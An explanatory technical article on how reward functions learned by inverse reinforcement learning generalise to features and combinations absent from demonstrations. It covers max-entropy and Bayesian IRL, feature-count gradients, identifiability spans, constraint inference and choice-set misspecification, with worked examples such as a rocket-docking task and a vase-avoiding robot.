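# How learned reward functions generalise to features and combinations missing from the demonstrations

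## How a reward function is learned from demonstrations

Reward learning methods infer what a person wants from a record of what the person does. They produce a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number for how desirable it is. A machine can then plan its own behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers use these methods when a task is easier to show than to specify. Driving well, for example, means trading off following distance, speed, lane position and much else. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for it. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it reverses reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it.

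A robot arm that has watched someone carry a few cups of coffee across a table may then have to carry a cup past a violin, which appeared in none of the demonstrations. It has no recordings from which to learn how far from the violin to stay. The right distance can be unclear even for objects that did appear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and so passes a laptop at varying distances. The trained robot keeps the cup upright but goes uncomfortably close to the laptop. The recordings alone don't show whether the laptop was unimportant or the person simply had too much to attend to.

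### States, features and weights

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process. A state *s* describes where the arm, the cup and the objects are at one moment. An action *a* is a move the arm can make, and transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. A policy π assigns probabilities to the actions in every state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of the expert, the person whose preferences the robot should learn.

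Few methods try to learn a separate reward for every state. Most describe each state by a short list of features, φ₁ to φₖ, and suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each weight is how much one unit of its feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. Merker and colleagues use four features for their coffee task: distance to the laptop, distance to a person, height above the table and uprightness of the cup. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses five features for a similar mug-delivery task and lets each weight be plus one, minus one or zero, which already gives 242 distinct preferences.

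The linear form has a convenient consequence. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Since the weights do not change from step to step, they come out of the sum:

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the expected feature counts, which are the average totals of each feature that the policy π accumulates along a trajectory. Averaging the same totals over the recorded demonstrations gives the empirical feature counts. Two policies with equal expected counts earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are.

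For example, suppose the score depends only on the number of time steps in which the cup tilts (weight −2) and the number in which it is close to the laptop (weight −1), with no discounting. A path with one tilted step and four steps near the laptop scores −6, as does a path with three tilted steps and none near the laptop. A path with one tilted step and two near the laptop scores higher, at −4.

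The linear formula can express a wide range of reward functions, because the designer chooses the features. Abbeel and Ng point out that it can express any reward function if every state–action pair has its own feature. But then nothing learned about one pair would carry over to another, so generalisation depends on features that many situations share.

### Three ways to infer the weights

Ng and Russell's early paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set is large and always includes the useless function that is zero everywhere. Three methods published between 2004 and 2008 handle this ambiguity in different ways, and most later work builds on at least one of them.

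Abbeel and Ng avoided the choice by asking only for a policy whose feature counts match the expert's. Their algorithm starts with a list containing one arbitrary policy. It looks for a weight vector of length at most 1 under which the expert outscores every policy on the list by the widest possible margin. A planner computes the best policy for those weights, the algorithm adds it to the list, and the search repeats until no weights give the expert a margin above a small tolerance ε. Some random mixture of the listed policies then has feature counts within ε of the expert's. Because the difference in value between the two is w · (μ(π) − μ(expert)), the learner comes within ε of the expert's reward for any true weight vector of length at most 1. Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm need not recover the true weights.

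Abbeel and Ng tested feature-count matching in a driving simulator, with two minutes of demonstration for each of five styles, including one that involved hitting as many other cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced every style, as far as they could judge by watching. However, matching the expert's feature counts ensures good performance only in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, because the counts depend on the start states and transition probabilities. In a different environment the expert's counts would be different, and the demonstrations don't include them.

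Matching also leaves the learner's behaviour open, since many policies, and many mixtures of policies, share the same counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the matter with a principle from statistics: among all probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's counts, take the one with maximum entropy, which is the one that adds no further preference for any trajectory. When actions have predictable results, that distribution has a simple form. With f(τ) for the feature counts of trajectory τ,

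P(τ | w) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to one. For environments with random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation. In the coffee example the two paths that score −6 are equally likely, and the path that scores −4 is e² times, or about 7.4 times, as likely as either.

Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The slope of the log-probability with respect to each weight is that feature's average count in the demonstrations minus the count predicted under the current weights. If people spend two steps near the laptop on average and the model predicts three and a half, the laptop weight goes down. The weights stop changing when the counts agree, so maximum-entropy IRL matches feature counts and adds a rule for choosing among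 the solutions that match them equally well.

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict the routes of 7,403 others from their origins and destinations. On average, the predicted route shared 78.79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.38% for a model that always picks the fastest route.

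Both of these methods work towards one answer. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had argued that a typical problem holds too little information for that, and gave an example with only four states in which at least three quite different rewards explain the same behaviour. They therefore keep a probability for every candidate reward. Bayes' rule supplies it:

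P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

The prior is the probability of each reward function before any demonstrations are seen. The likelihood is based on the assumption that the expert usually picks good actions. In state *s*, the probability of action *a* is proportional to exp(α Q*(s, a, R)), where Q* is the total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and α expresses confidence in the expert's skill. Because the expert's policy does not change over time, the likelihood of the demonstrations is the product of the probabilities of the separate actions. Where the demonstrations don't determine a weight, its estimate depends on the prior. The learner can then plan with the average reward under the updated distribution, which Ramachandran and Amir prove minimises the expected loss of value.

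The maximum-entropy and Bayesian models are similar but can assign different probabilities to the same routes. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third. The Bayesian model's action-by-action likelihood splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. The difference was small on the taxi data, where weights fitted with the action-by-action likelihood produced routes that matched 77.74% of the distance, about one percentage point less than with maximum-entropy IRL.

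Researchers still build on all three. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, develop their theory for an optimal expert, a maximum-entropy expert and Ramachandran and Amir's expert. Merker and colleagues fit a linear reward by maximum entropy and add a separate measure of the demonstrator's attention to each feature. Hwang and colleagues keep the maximum-entropy objective but replace the weighted sum with a neural network. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies feature matching to payment fraud, and *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) applies the 2007 likelihood, unchanged, to several experts at once.

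### Why a reward should travel further than a copied policy

Behaviour cloning skips the reward and trains a model to map each recorded state to the action the expert took there. This works while conditions stay the same, but if the laptop is moved or the gripper starts to slip a little, a motion that was right before may be wrong. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that even a change in how noisy the actions are can make a learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to revise it. A reward function still applies after such a change because it concerns outcomes. A planner computes new actions from the reward function and a description of the new scene.

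Abbeel and Ng tested generalisation to new positions on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. A copying program repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations than the reward learner, which came close to the expert's performance after a few. Each weight applies to all 256 cells of a region, so the learner can infer the reward of unvisited cells from visited ones in the same region. In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues assumed that a driver's preferences do not depend on the destination, and one set of weights then predicted trips to many destinations. Both tests kept the same map and features, so they show transfer to new positions and goals but not to a kind of road that no driver had used.

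In more recent work, researchers say only that rewards transfer in principle. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that demonstrations in a single environment determine only some aspects of the reward, and which aspects depends on that environment. The learned reward is therefore safe to use only where the same aspects matter. Lazzati and Metelli make the related point that rewards which fit the recorded behaviour equally well can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The planner follows whatever weights it receives, including those that the demonstrations barely constrained.

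### Four gaps in the evidence

Demonstrations can leave a weight in doubt for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

A *rare feature* occurs in the demonstrations so seldom that its count comes from only a handful of events. A month of recorded commuting may include one encounter with a horse and rider. If the driver hung back, the reason may have been the horse or a red light further on. Merker and colleagues mention obstacles at the edge of the robot's workspace, which a demonstrator rarely has to deal with.

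An *absent feature* has a count of zero in every demonstration. In the coffee recordings, time spent near a violin is an absent feature. There may have been no violin in the room, or the person may have avoided it. The count is zero in both cases, but how much we can infer from it about the feature's weight depends on whether the demonstrator could have gone near a violin.

The demonstrations may also show a feature in only one orientation. Suppose the laptop always stood to the left of the cup's path and the person always curved to the right. If the laptop is later placed on the right, a human onlooker would expect the mirror image of the old path, but the recordings contain no example of it. Abbeel and Ng's driving data have the same gap. In one driving style, the demonstrator kept to the right-hand lane and avoided other cars by swerving off the road, always on the right. The feature count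 for driving off the road was 0.2908 on the right and 0.0000 on the left. Their model treats the two sides as different features, each with its own weight.

In an *unseen combination*, each feature value occurs somewhere in the demonstrations but the values never occur together. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) studies the preference that a robot should avoid a laptop when it carries an open cup but need not when the cup is closed. Demonstrations could miss the combination of open cup and laptop if people carried open cups only across an empty table and only closed cups past the laptop. Open cups and laptops would both be common in the data, but the one case where the preference matters would be missing. A reward with one weight for open cups and another for nearness to the laptop can only add the two effects together. It cannot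 represent the danger of a spill on the keyboard, which is an interaction, an effect that the two features have jointly and neither has alone.

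## What a missing feature does and does not reveal

A violin count of zero is good evidence of a preference if a violin lay beside the shortest route and the person carried the cup around it every time, but it is no evidence if the room had no violin. Maximum-entropy IRL can distinguish these cases because its estimate depends on both what the person did and what they could have done.

### The empirical count minus the expected count

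Take m demonstrations, τ₁ to τₘ, and write f̃ for their average feature counts. Under the maximum-entropy model, the average log-probability of a demonstration is

L(w) = (1/m) Σᵢ log P(τᵢ | w) = w · f̃ − log Z(w)

with Z(w) summing over all possible trajectories, as before. To find the best weight for feature j, differentiate with respect to wⱼ. The term w · f̃ contributes f̃ⱼ. The term log Z(w) contributes

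∂ log Z(w) / ∂wⱼ = Σ fⱼ(τ) exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w) = Σ fⱼ(τ) P(τ | w) = E_w[fⱼ]

because exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w) is the model's probability for τ. The slope is therefore

∂L/∂wⱼ = f̃ⱼ − E_w[fⱼ]

which is the empirical feature count minus the expected one. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same slope by starting from the requirement that the counts match. They attach a price to any mismatch in each feature, and those prices turn out to be the reward weights.

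Only f̃ⱼ comes from the recordings. The expected count comes from the trajectories that the model treats as possible, most of which nobody took.

Suppose feature j never occurs in the demonstrations and its count can't be negative. If at least one possible trajectory includes the feature, its expected count is above zero for every finite weight, so the slope is always negative. Lowering the weight always improves the fit, though by less and less, and the estimate diverges to minus infinity. If no possible trajectory includes the feature, its expected count is also zero, so the slope is zero at every weight and the prior alone determines the estimate.

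We can't learn a feature's weight from demonstrations if every possible trajectory contains the same amount of that feature, whether because nobody could reach it or because nobody could avoid it. If every route to the kitchen passes the laptop for exactly three steps, the factor exp(3wⱼ) appears in the numerator of every trajectory's probability and in every term of Z(w), so it cancels. More generally, the second derivative of L with respect to wⱼ is minus the probability-weighted variance of the feature's count across trajectories, so a demonstration is more informative about a weight when the feature varies more among the things a person might plausibly have done.

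Availability is a matter of degree. A violin at the far end of the house is reachable, but only by a long detour to which the model already assigns a very low probability. The violin feature's expected count is therefore tiny, and so is the gradient on its weight.

### How much one refusal is worth

In a one-step example, a person chooses n times between two routes that are identical except that one passes a violin. The plain route has reward 0 and the violin route has reward w. The model gives the violin route a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−w)) each time. If the person always takes the plain route, the log-likelihood is −n log(1 + exp(w)), which keeps rising as w falls.

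A prior stops the slide. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the learner adds −w²/2 to the log-likelihood. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

w = −n / (1 + exp(−w))

The equation has no simple closed solution, but it is easy to solve numerically.

| Choices, all avoiding the violin (n) | Violin count | Most probable w | Predicted chance of the violin route next time |
|---|---|---|---|
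| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −0.40 | 40% |
| 10 | 0 | −1.63 | 16% |
| 100 | 0 | −3.36 | 3% |

The violin count is zero in every row, but the rows differ in how many chances there were to raise it. A learner that stored only how often each feature occurred could not tell them apart. The figures also depend on the prior. One refusal under a prior with variance 100 gives −3.36, the same as a hundred refusals under a prior with variance 1. Even ten refusals leave considerable doubt, since the updated distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.65 near its peak, compared with 1 before any choices.

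Rare choices cause a similar problem. If the person takes the violin route k times out of n, the best-fitting weight without a prior is log(k/(n − k)). That weight is −6.9 if they take the route once in a thousand choices and minus infinity if they never take it, so a single choice changes the estimate by an infinite amount. With the Gaussian prior, the two estimates are about −5.1 and −5.2.

The effect is worst when the feature was available only once. The driver who met one horse and rider in a month of commuting either hung back or overtook. Without a prior, the estimated weight for passing horses is minus infinity if the driver hung back and plus infinity if the driver overtook. With the prior, the estimates are −0.40 and +0.40, which are more sensible after one event.

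Ziebart and colleagues knew that sample counts are uncertain. They cite a proof by Dudík and Schapire that allowing for this uncertainty amounts to penalising the size of each weight, more heavily where the count is less certain. The training procedure they used on the taxi data had a similar effect.

### Children and scarce toys

Small children also take availability into account. In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010), children aged 3 and 4 watched a squirrel puppet take five toys of one kind, such as red discs, out of a box. For some children, the box held only red discs. For others, half the toys were red discs and half were blue flowers, and for a third group only 18% were red discs. The experimenter then put a red disc, a blue flower and an unfamiliar yellow cylinder in front of the child and asked which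 one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice with different toys.

Squirrel took five discs and no flowers in all three conditions, but the children's answers differed. On average they chose the disc 0.96 times out of 2 when the box held only discs, 1.29 times when it was half discs and 1.67 times when discs were scarce. Random picking would give 0.67. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*, children between 18 and 24 months old also inferred a preference when an adult took five toys of a kind that made up 18% of the box, but not when that kind made up 82%.

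The slope derived above predicts the same ordering. Before any learning, with all weights at zero, the expected number of discs in five draws under the model is 5 from the box of discs, 2.5 from the half-and-half box and 0.9 from the box with 18% discs. Subtracting these from the observed five leaves 0, 2.5 and 4.1. The absence of flowers from Squirrel's choices also fits this pattern, since Squirrel passed over many flowers in the 18% box and the box of discs contained none.

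In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) fitted a model of this kind to the children's answers. In their model, the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value, and the values of features have a Gaussian prior. The model matched the answers closely, except that it treated the box of discs as completely uninformative, while the children slightly favoured the disc. This tendency did not differ significantly from chance, but Lucas and colleagues suggest that it may have arisen because Squirrel could have left the box alone. When they added one unseen alternative to each choice, the fit improved. They predict that the tendency should disappear if the children know that Squirrel has to take something.

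So the children's inference assumes that Squirrel could see and reach the flowers. It also requires the child to have some idea of whether Squirrel could have taken nothing.

### A rocket that never accelerates hard

The absence of two things from the demonstrations can be strong evidence that people dislike both, but no evidence about which is worse. Stuart Armstrong gives an example in two posts. In the first *Goal completion* post, an AI has to fly a passenger to a space station. It knows the destination and that longer flights are worse, and it has to infer the rest of the reward from flights by human pilots, who fly perfectly.

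In the second *Goal completion* post, the rocket starts at rest, 36 squares from the station. Each turn it moves by its current velocity, and then the velocity changes by an acceleration between −3 and 3. It docks when it reaches the station with velocity zero. Every turn before it docks carries a penalty of 1. Accelerations of size 2, forwards or backwards, make passengers uncomfortable and carry a further penalty of 10. Those of size 3 kill some passengers and carry a further penalty of 1,000.

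The pilots use only size 1. They cover the 36 squares to the dock in 12 turns, speeding up for six (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 squares) and braking for six (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1). With size 2, a pilot could cover the same distance in nine turns by speeding up for two (0 + 2), coasting for one (4), speeding up for two more (4 + 6) and braking for four (8 + 6 + 4 + 2). With size 3, a pilot could do it in seven turns by speeding up for three (0 + 3 + 6), coasting for one (9) and braking for three (9 + 6 + 3). Under the true reward, the total penalties for the three plans are 12, 89 and 6,007.

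Both kinds of hard acceleration were available and would have saved time, so the learner can infer that both carry a penalty. It can also calculate a minimum for each penalty. The nine-turn plan uses eight accelerations of size 2 to save three turns, so the penalty for each must be at least three eighths of a turn. The seven-turn plan uses six accelerations of size 3 to save five turns, so the penalty for each must be at least five sixths of a turn. A commenter on the first post made the same general point, that the flights imply a minimum penalty.

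No plan can save more than five turns, so any two penalties above 5 fit the flights perfectly. The penalties could be 10 for size 2 and 1,000 for size 3, or the reverse. A rocket with the reversed penalties would fly just like the human pilots until it had to hurry, and would then choose size 3, which kills passengers, over size 2, which only causes discomfort. More flights from the same starting point would not rule out the reversed penalties. Without a prior, the maximum-entropy weights for both sizes fall without limit. A Gaussian prior makes them finite, but their values then depend on the model's expected frequency of each size, which is unrelated to the harm that size does.

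Armstrong suggests showing the learner flights made in extreme circumstances, such as a rush to deliver medical supplies. If those pilots used size 2 and still avoided size 3, the learner could tell that size 3 carries the larger penalty.

The first post also includes a feature whose absence from the demonstrations reveals almost nothing about what the pilot values. A pair of dice hangs in the windshield and flies off if the rocket overshoots the station. In every demonstration the passenger survives and the dice stay on, so neither feature varies. Killing the passenger would have saved time, so avoiding it is evidence that the pilot values the passenger's life. Overshooting would not have saved time, so a pilot who didn't care about the dice would fly the same way as one who valued them.

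Sometimes a relevant feature is missing from the learner's own list. Armstrong considers a simpler rocket with accelerations only up to size 2 and a learner that has no feature for hard acceleration. The learner can match the pilots' counts on the features it does have by following the nine-turn plan with probability γ³ and otherwise never docking. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the trip is uncomfortable 73% of the time and the rocket never arrives the other 27%. The discounted time spent docked is still exactly the same as the pilots', so matching the listed features guarantees little when a relevant one is missing. Varying the starting positions doesn't help, because the learner still has no feature that represents what is wrong with accelerations of size 2.

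### Inferring what is forbidden

A weight of minus infinity is absurd for a mild preference but reasonable for a rule, such as that pedestrians never walk through walls. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use missing features to find such rules. They assume the learner already knows the ordinary reward, such as reaching the goal by a short path, and ask which states, actions or features must be off limits to explain what people did.

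A constraint removes trajectories from the sum Z(w). If the removed trajectories had total probability q under the unconstrained model, every remaining trajectory becomes 1/(1 − q) times as likely. The best constraint removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration. Suppose the known reward predicts that 40% of people will cross a certain patch of floor, but none of the ten people recorded do. Forbidding the patch makes the ten recordings about 165 times as likely. If the predicted share were one in a thousand, forbidding the patch would make them only 1.01 times as likely.

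Every such constraint improves the fit a little, however, so without a stopping rule the method would forbid everything that the demonstrators did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time, starting with the one that improves the fit most, and stopping when the next one improves the match between predicted and observed behaviour by less than a set threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of the objective that penalises each constraint in the set.

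In a simulated test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, every constraint the method added was real, but it missed one, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right along the bottom edge, so hardly anyone would have moved that way even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a low threshold, the method could fit the data very well while adding many constraints that did not exist.

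Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned the ordinary reward from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle, so they had measured directly where people would otherwise go. The method then placed constraints in the middle of the obstacle, but it missed some blocked cells and marked three free ones.

The method needs the right reward and an accurate model of every move that would be possible without the constraints. It also needs demonstrations that never break a rule, because a single violation prevents it from inferring that rule. If the assumed reward is wrong, the method will mispredict where people would have gone and may explain the error with a rule that does not exist.

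### What an unbroken vase says about its owner

In some cases the learner has no demonstrations. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a robot usually arrives in a place where people have already been acting. If a fragile vase is still intact in the middle of a busy room, the residents have probably been walking around it.

The algorithm's only input is the state of the room when the robot arrives. It covers everything the resident, Alice, might have done over the previous T steps to leave the room in that state. It computes a slope for each possible past, like the one derived above but corrected for chance events, then averages the slopes according to how probable each past is. A Gaussian prior keeps the weights moderate.

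In a small simulated room, Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase. When the vase stood on a route that Alice could easily have taken, the algorithm gave broken vases a negative weight and the robot went around. Shah and colleagues then moved the vase into the robot's path but well away from Alice's shortest path. She would have left it intact there whether or not she cared about it, so the weight came out near zero and the robot walked through the vase. Two simpler methods, which penalise the robot for changing things or for closing off options, kept the vase intact in both rooms. They need no evidence about Alice, but they also avoid changes that she would want, and neither could infer from a basket of apples that she likes to have apples picked.

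The result for the distant vase depended on Shah and colleagues telling the algorithm that Alice started in the bottom left corner. When they allowed any starting place, she could have started at the purple door, where the shortest route to her goal led through the vase. The unbroken vase was then evidence about her preferences, and the robot avoided it. In the original room, the same change weakened the evidence because many of the added starting places gave Alice no chance to break the vase.

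The assumed length of the past also matters. The longer Alice is assumed to have lived with the vase, the more chances she had to break it, and the stronger the evidence that she cares about it. But if she has also had a hundred steps to pick apples and her basket holds only two, she can't be very interested in apples.

The method needs a list of relevant features and a model of how actions change the room, both of which Shah and colleagues supplied by hand. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced both with learned components and reproduced a skill in a simulated robot from a single observed state. Even with a perfect model of the room, the method would miss conditions that people value but never had to maintain. Shah and colleagues give the example of atmospheric oxygen, which is there despite human activity rather than because of it.

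### When the learner is wrong about the alternatives

All these inferences depend on which options the learner believes the person had. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon and colleagues make those options explicit by modelling many kinds of human feedback as a choice from a set. An untrodden carpet, for example, is one of the states the residents could have produced, so leaving it untrodden counts as a choice.

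A learner can easily be wrong about which options the demonstrator considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they did not notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they prefer flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. A commenter on Armstrong's first post worried similarly that if pilots spend ten turns on a paper checklist before takeoff, the learner might conclude that sitting still for ten turns is valuable in itself.

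Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in small grid worlds containing lava. They gave a simulated person and a simulated robot different sets of possible paths, and the robot wrongly assumed that the person was choosing from the robot's set. The mistake was harmless in most cases, and the median loss of reward was zero for each of the five kinds of mismatch they tested. The large losses came when the best path was in the robot's set but not the person's, and each set also contained paths that the other lacked. In the worst of these cases, the person's choice looked like the worst possible one under their true preferences, and the robot moved towards the opposite of what they wanted.

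They also tried a more natural mistake. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed they could also choose paths that ended elsewhere, including one that avoided the lava completely. When the person chose a long path to the goal that touched lava, the robot interpreted this as turning down a way to avoid it. The plan based on the weights inferred from that one demonstration scored 0.666 less in true reward than a plan based on the correct set of paths.

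Modelling approximations can also change which options count as available. Ziebart and colleagues summed over a limited class of reasonably good routes to save computing time. A type of road found only on routes outside that class would count as unavailable, even though drivers could have used it. Chance outcomes cause a different error. Gleave and Toyer describe a choice between a safe route to a prize and a shortcut that leads to the prize half the time and to disaster the other half. The simple maximum-entropy formula treats the shortcut's successful outcome as a path that the person could choose for a small fixed penalty. Someone who takes the safe route then appears to have rejected a quick and certain prize, when no such option existed. Gleave and Toyer therefore recommend the causal version of the method when outcomes are random.

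When a feature never occurs in the recordings, the learner can make two opposite errors about which routes were open. If it counts the violin route as open when a locked door blocked it, the violin's weight falls with every recording, although nobody ever avoided a violin. If it leaves out a violin route that was open, the weight stays at the prior however many times the person avoided it. Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot can easily detect an omission when someone does something it had thought impossible, and can then fall back on a safe default. It can't detect the omission this way when the feature is absent, because nobody in the recordings took the omitted route.

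## Why unseen combinations are left undetermined

A robot that watched someone carry cups through the same room forever would learn exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation that arises there, and nothing more. Many reward functions would still fit this behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli call the set of rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour, under a given model of how reward leads to behaviour, the feasible set. Whether the expert is modelled as optimal, maximum-entropy or Bayesian, this set contains arbitrarily large rewards even when the learner knows the expert's policy perfectly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no estimator can distinguish two rewards that produce the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, because the data look the same under both.

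*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what unlimited demonstrations leave undetermined about the reward. Maximum-entropy and Bayesian experts sometimes take every action, so their trajectories reveal the policy in every state reachable from the start. Rewards for unreachable steps can take any value. An expert who takes only the best actions reveals less. The reward is also nearly unconstrained in states that this expert could reach but never visits, as long as visiting them would not have been an improvement.

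If no demonstration room held both a cup of coffee and a laptop, the demonstrator could not have carried coffee over a laptop. A learner with a separate reward for every state could give that step a reward of +1,000 or −1,000 and fit the demonstrations equally well. Using features shared across states prevents this, but only for some new situations.

### Which comparisons the data can settle

Take the maximum-entropy model with a linear reward and predictable actions. For two trajectories with the same starting point, Z(w) cancels and leaves

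log [P(τ₁ | w) / P(τ₂ | w)] = w · (f(τ₁) − f(τ₂))

With unlimited demonstrations, the learner can work out the left-hand side for every pair of trajectories that the person could have chosen between. This gives it w · d for every tested difference d, where d is the difference in feature counts between two such trajectories. If two new trajectories differ in feature counts by c₁d₁ + c₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are tested differences, then their rewards differ by c₁(w · d₁) + c₂(w · d₂). The learner can calculate this without having seen either trajectory.

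The set of all such combinations is the span of the tested differences. If a new difference d lies outside the span, there is some vector v at right angles to every tested difference but not to d. Adding any multiple c of v to the weights leaves the probability of every demonstration unchanged, but it shifts the new comparison by c(v · d), which can be any number. The feasible set therefore contains weights that produce every possible answer, from a strong preference for one trajectory to a strong preference for the other.

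In the earlier coffee example, a path with one tilted step and four steps near the laptop was as good as a path with three tilted steps and none near the laptop. Suppose these are the only two paths in the room and the person takes each half the time. The learner can infer that a tilted step counts twice as much as a step near the laptop, and therefore that five tilted steps with none near the laptop are as good as one tilted step with eight near it. But it can't determine whether two steps near the laptop are better than four. Weights of −2 for a tilted step and −1 for a step near the laptop fit the data, but so do +2 and +1, which would make the robot favour tilting the cup and moving near laptops.

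Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version that also covers actions with chance outcomes. Two weight vectors produce the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in a certain subspace that does not depend on the true weights. An engineer who knows the room and the feature list can therefore work out, before anyone records a demonstration, which differences in the weights demonstrations cannot reveal.

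A perfect expert's choices settle fewer comparisons. Each choice shows that the chosen trajectory scores at least as high as the rejected one, but not how large the gap is. A new comparison follows only if the difference between its two trajectories is a sum of non-negative multiples of tested differences (chosen minus rejected). This is why the perfect pilots in Armstrong's rocket example revealed a minimum for each penalty but not its exact size.

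### Features that always occur together

Suppose every laptop in the recordings sits on a stack of papers, and the person's choices show that passing over the two together lowers the reward by 3. Whenever two paths are compared, the laptop and paper features differ by the same amount, so the data determine only the sum of their weights.

| Laptop weight | Papers weight | Both together (seen) | Laptop alone (new) | Papers alone (new) |
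|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| −8 | +5 | −3 | −8 | +5 |

All four rows fit the demonstrations perfectly, including the last, which would make the robot take detours to pass over papers. A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and equal variances selects the first row because it has the smallest sum of squared weights. Near a laptop without papers, the robot will then be half as careful as it should be if the person cares only about the laptop, and it will make pointless detours if the person cares only about the papers.

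The even split also depends on the units. If the engineer counts papers in half-stacks, so that each stack counts as 2, the same prior assigns −0.6 to the laptop and −2.4 to the stack, even though nothing about the person has changed.

The learner may also have no feature for papers. It then attributes the whole −3 to the laptop, and nothing in its model indicates that the papers might account for some of it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model omits part of the state, the learned reward can absorb beliefs, constraints and other influences that are not preferences.

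The papers would be a spurious feature if the person cared only about the laptop. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) analyses the same problem in reward models for language models, where a response may have spurious properties as well as the ones that make it good. It proves that a learner can separate the two under certain conditions, mainly that the data come from environments where the spurious properties vary while the relation between the relevant properties and the reward stays the same. In the coffee task, that means recording the person in rooms where some laptops have no papers under them.

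### Combinations with an effect of their own

Suppose that carrying coffee is harmless and passing over a laptop is harmless, but doing both at once has a penalty of 10. The demonstrations cover only the first three scenes below, because the fourth was not possible in any of the rooms.

| Scene | In the demonstrations | True reward | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty hands, bare table | Yes | 0 | 0 |
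| Coffee, bare table | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Empty hands, over a laptop | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee, over a laptop | No | −10 | 0 |

An additive model has one weight for coffee and one for the laptop. The first three scenes show that both weights are zero, so the model must predict 0 + 0 = 0 for the fourth. This comparison meets the span condition, because the fourth scene differs from the first by the sum of two tested differences. The prediction is still wrong, because the true reward is not a weighted sum of the listed features, and the span condition guarantees a correct answer only when it is.

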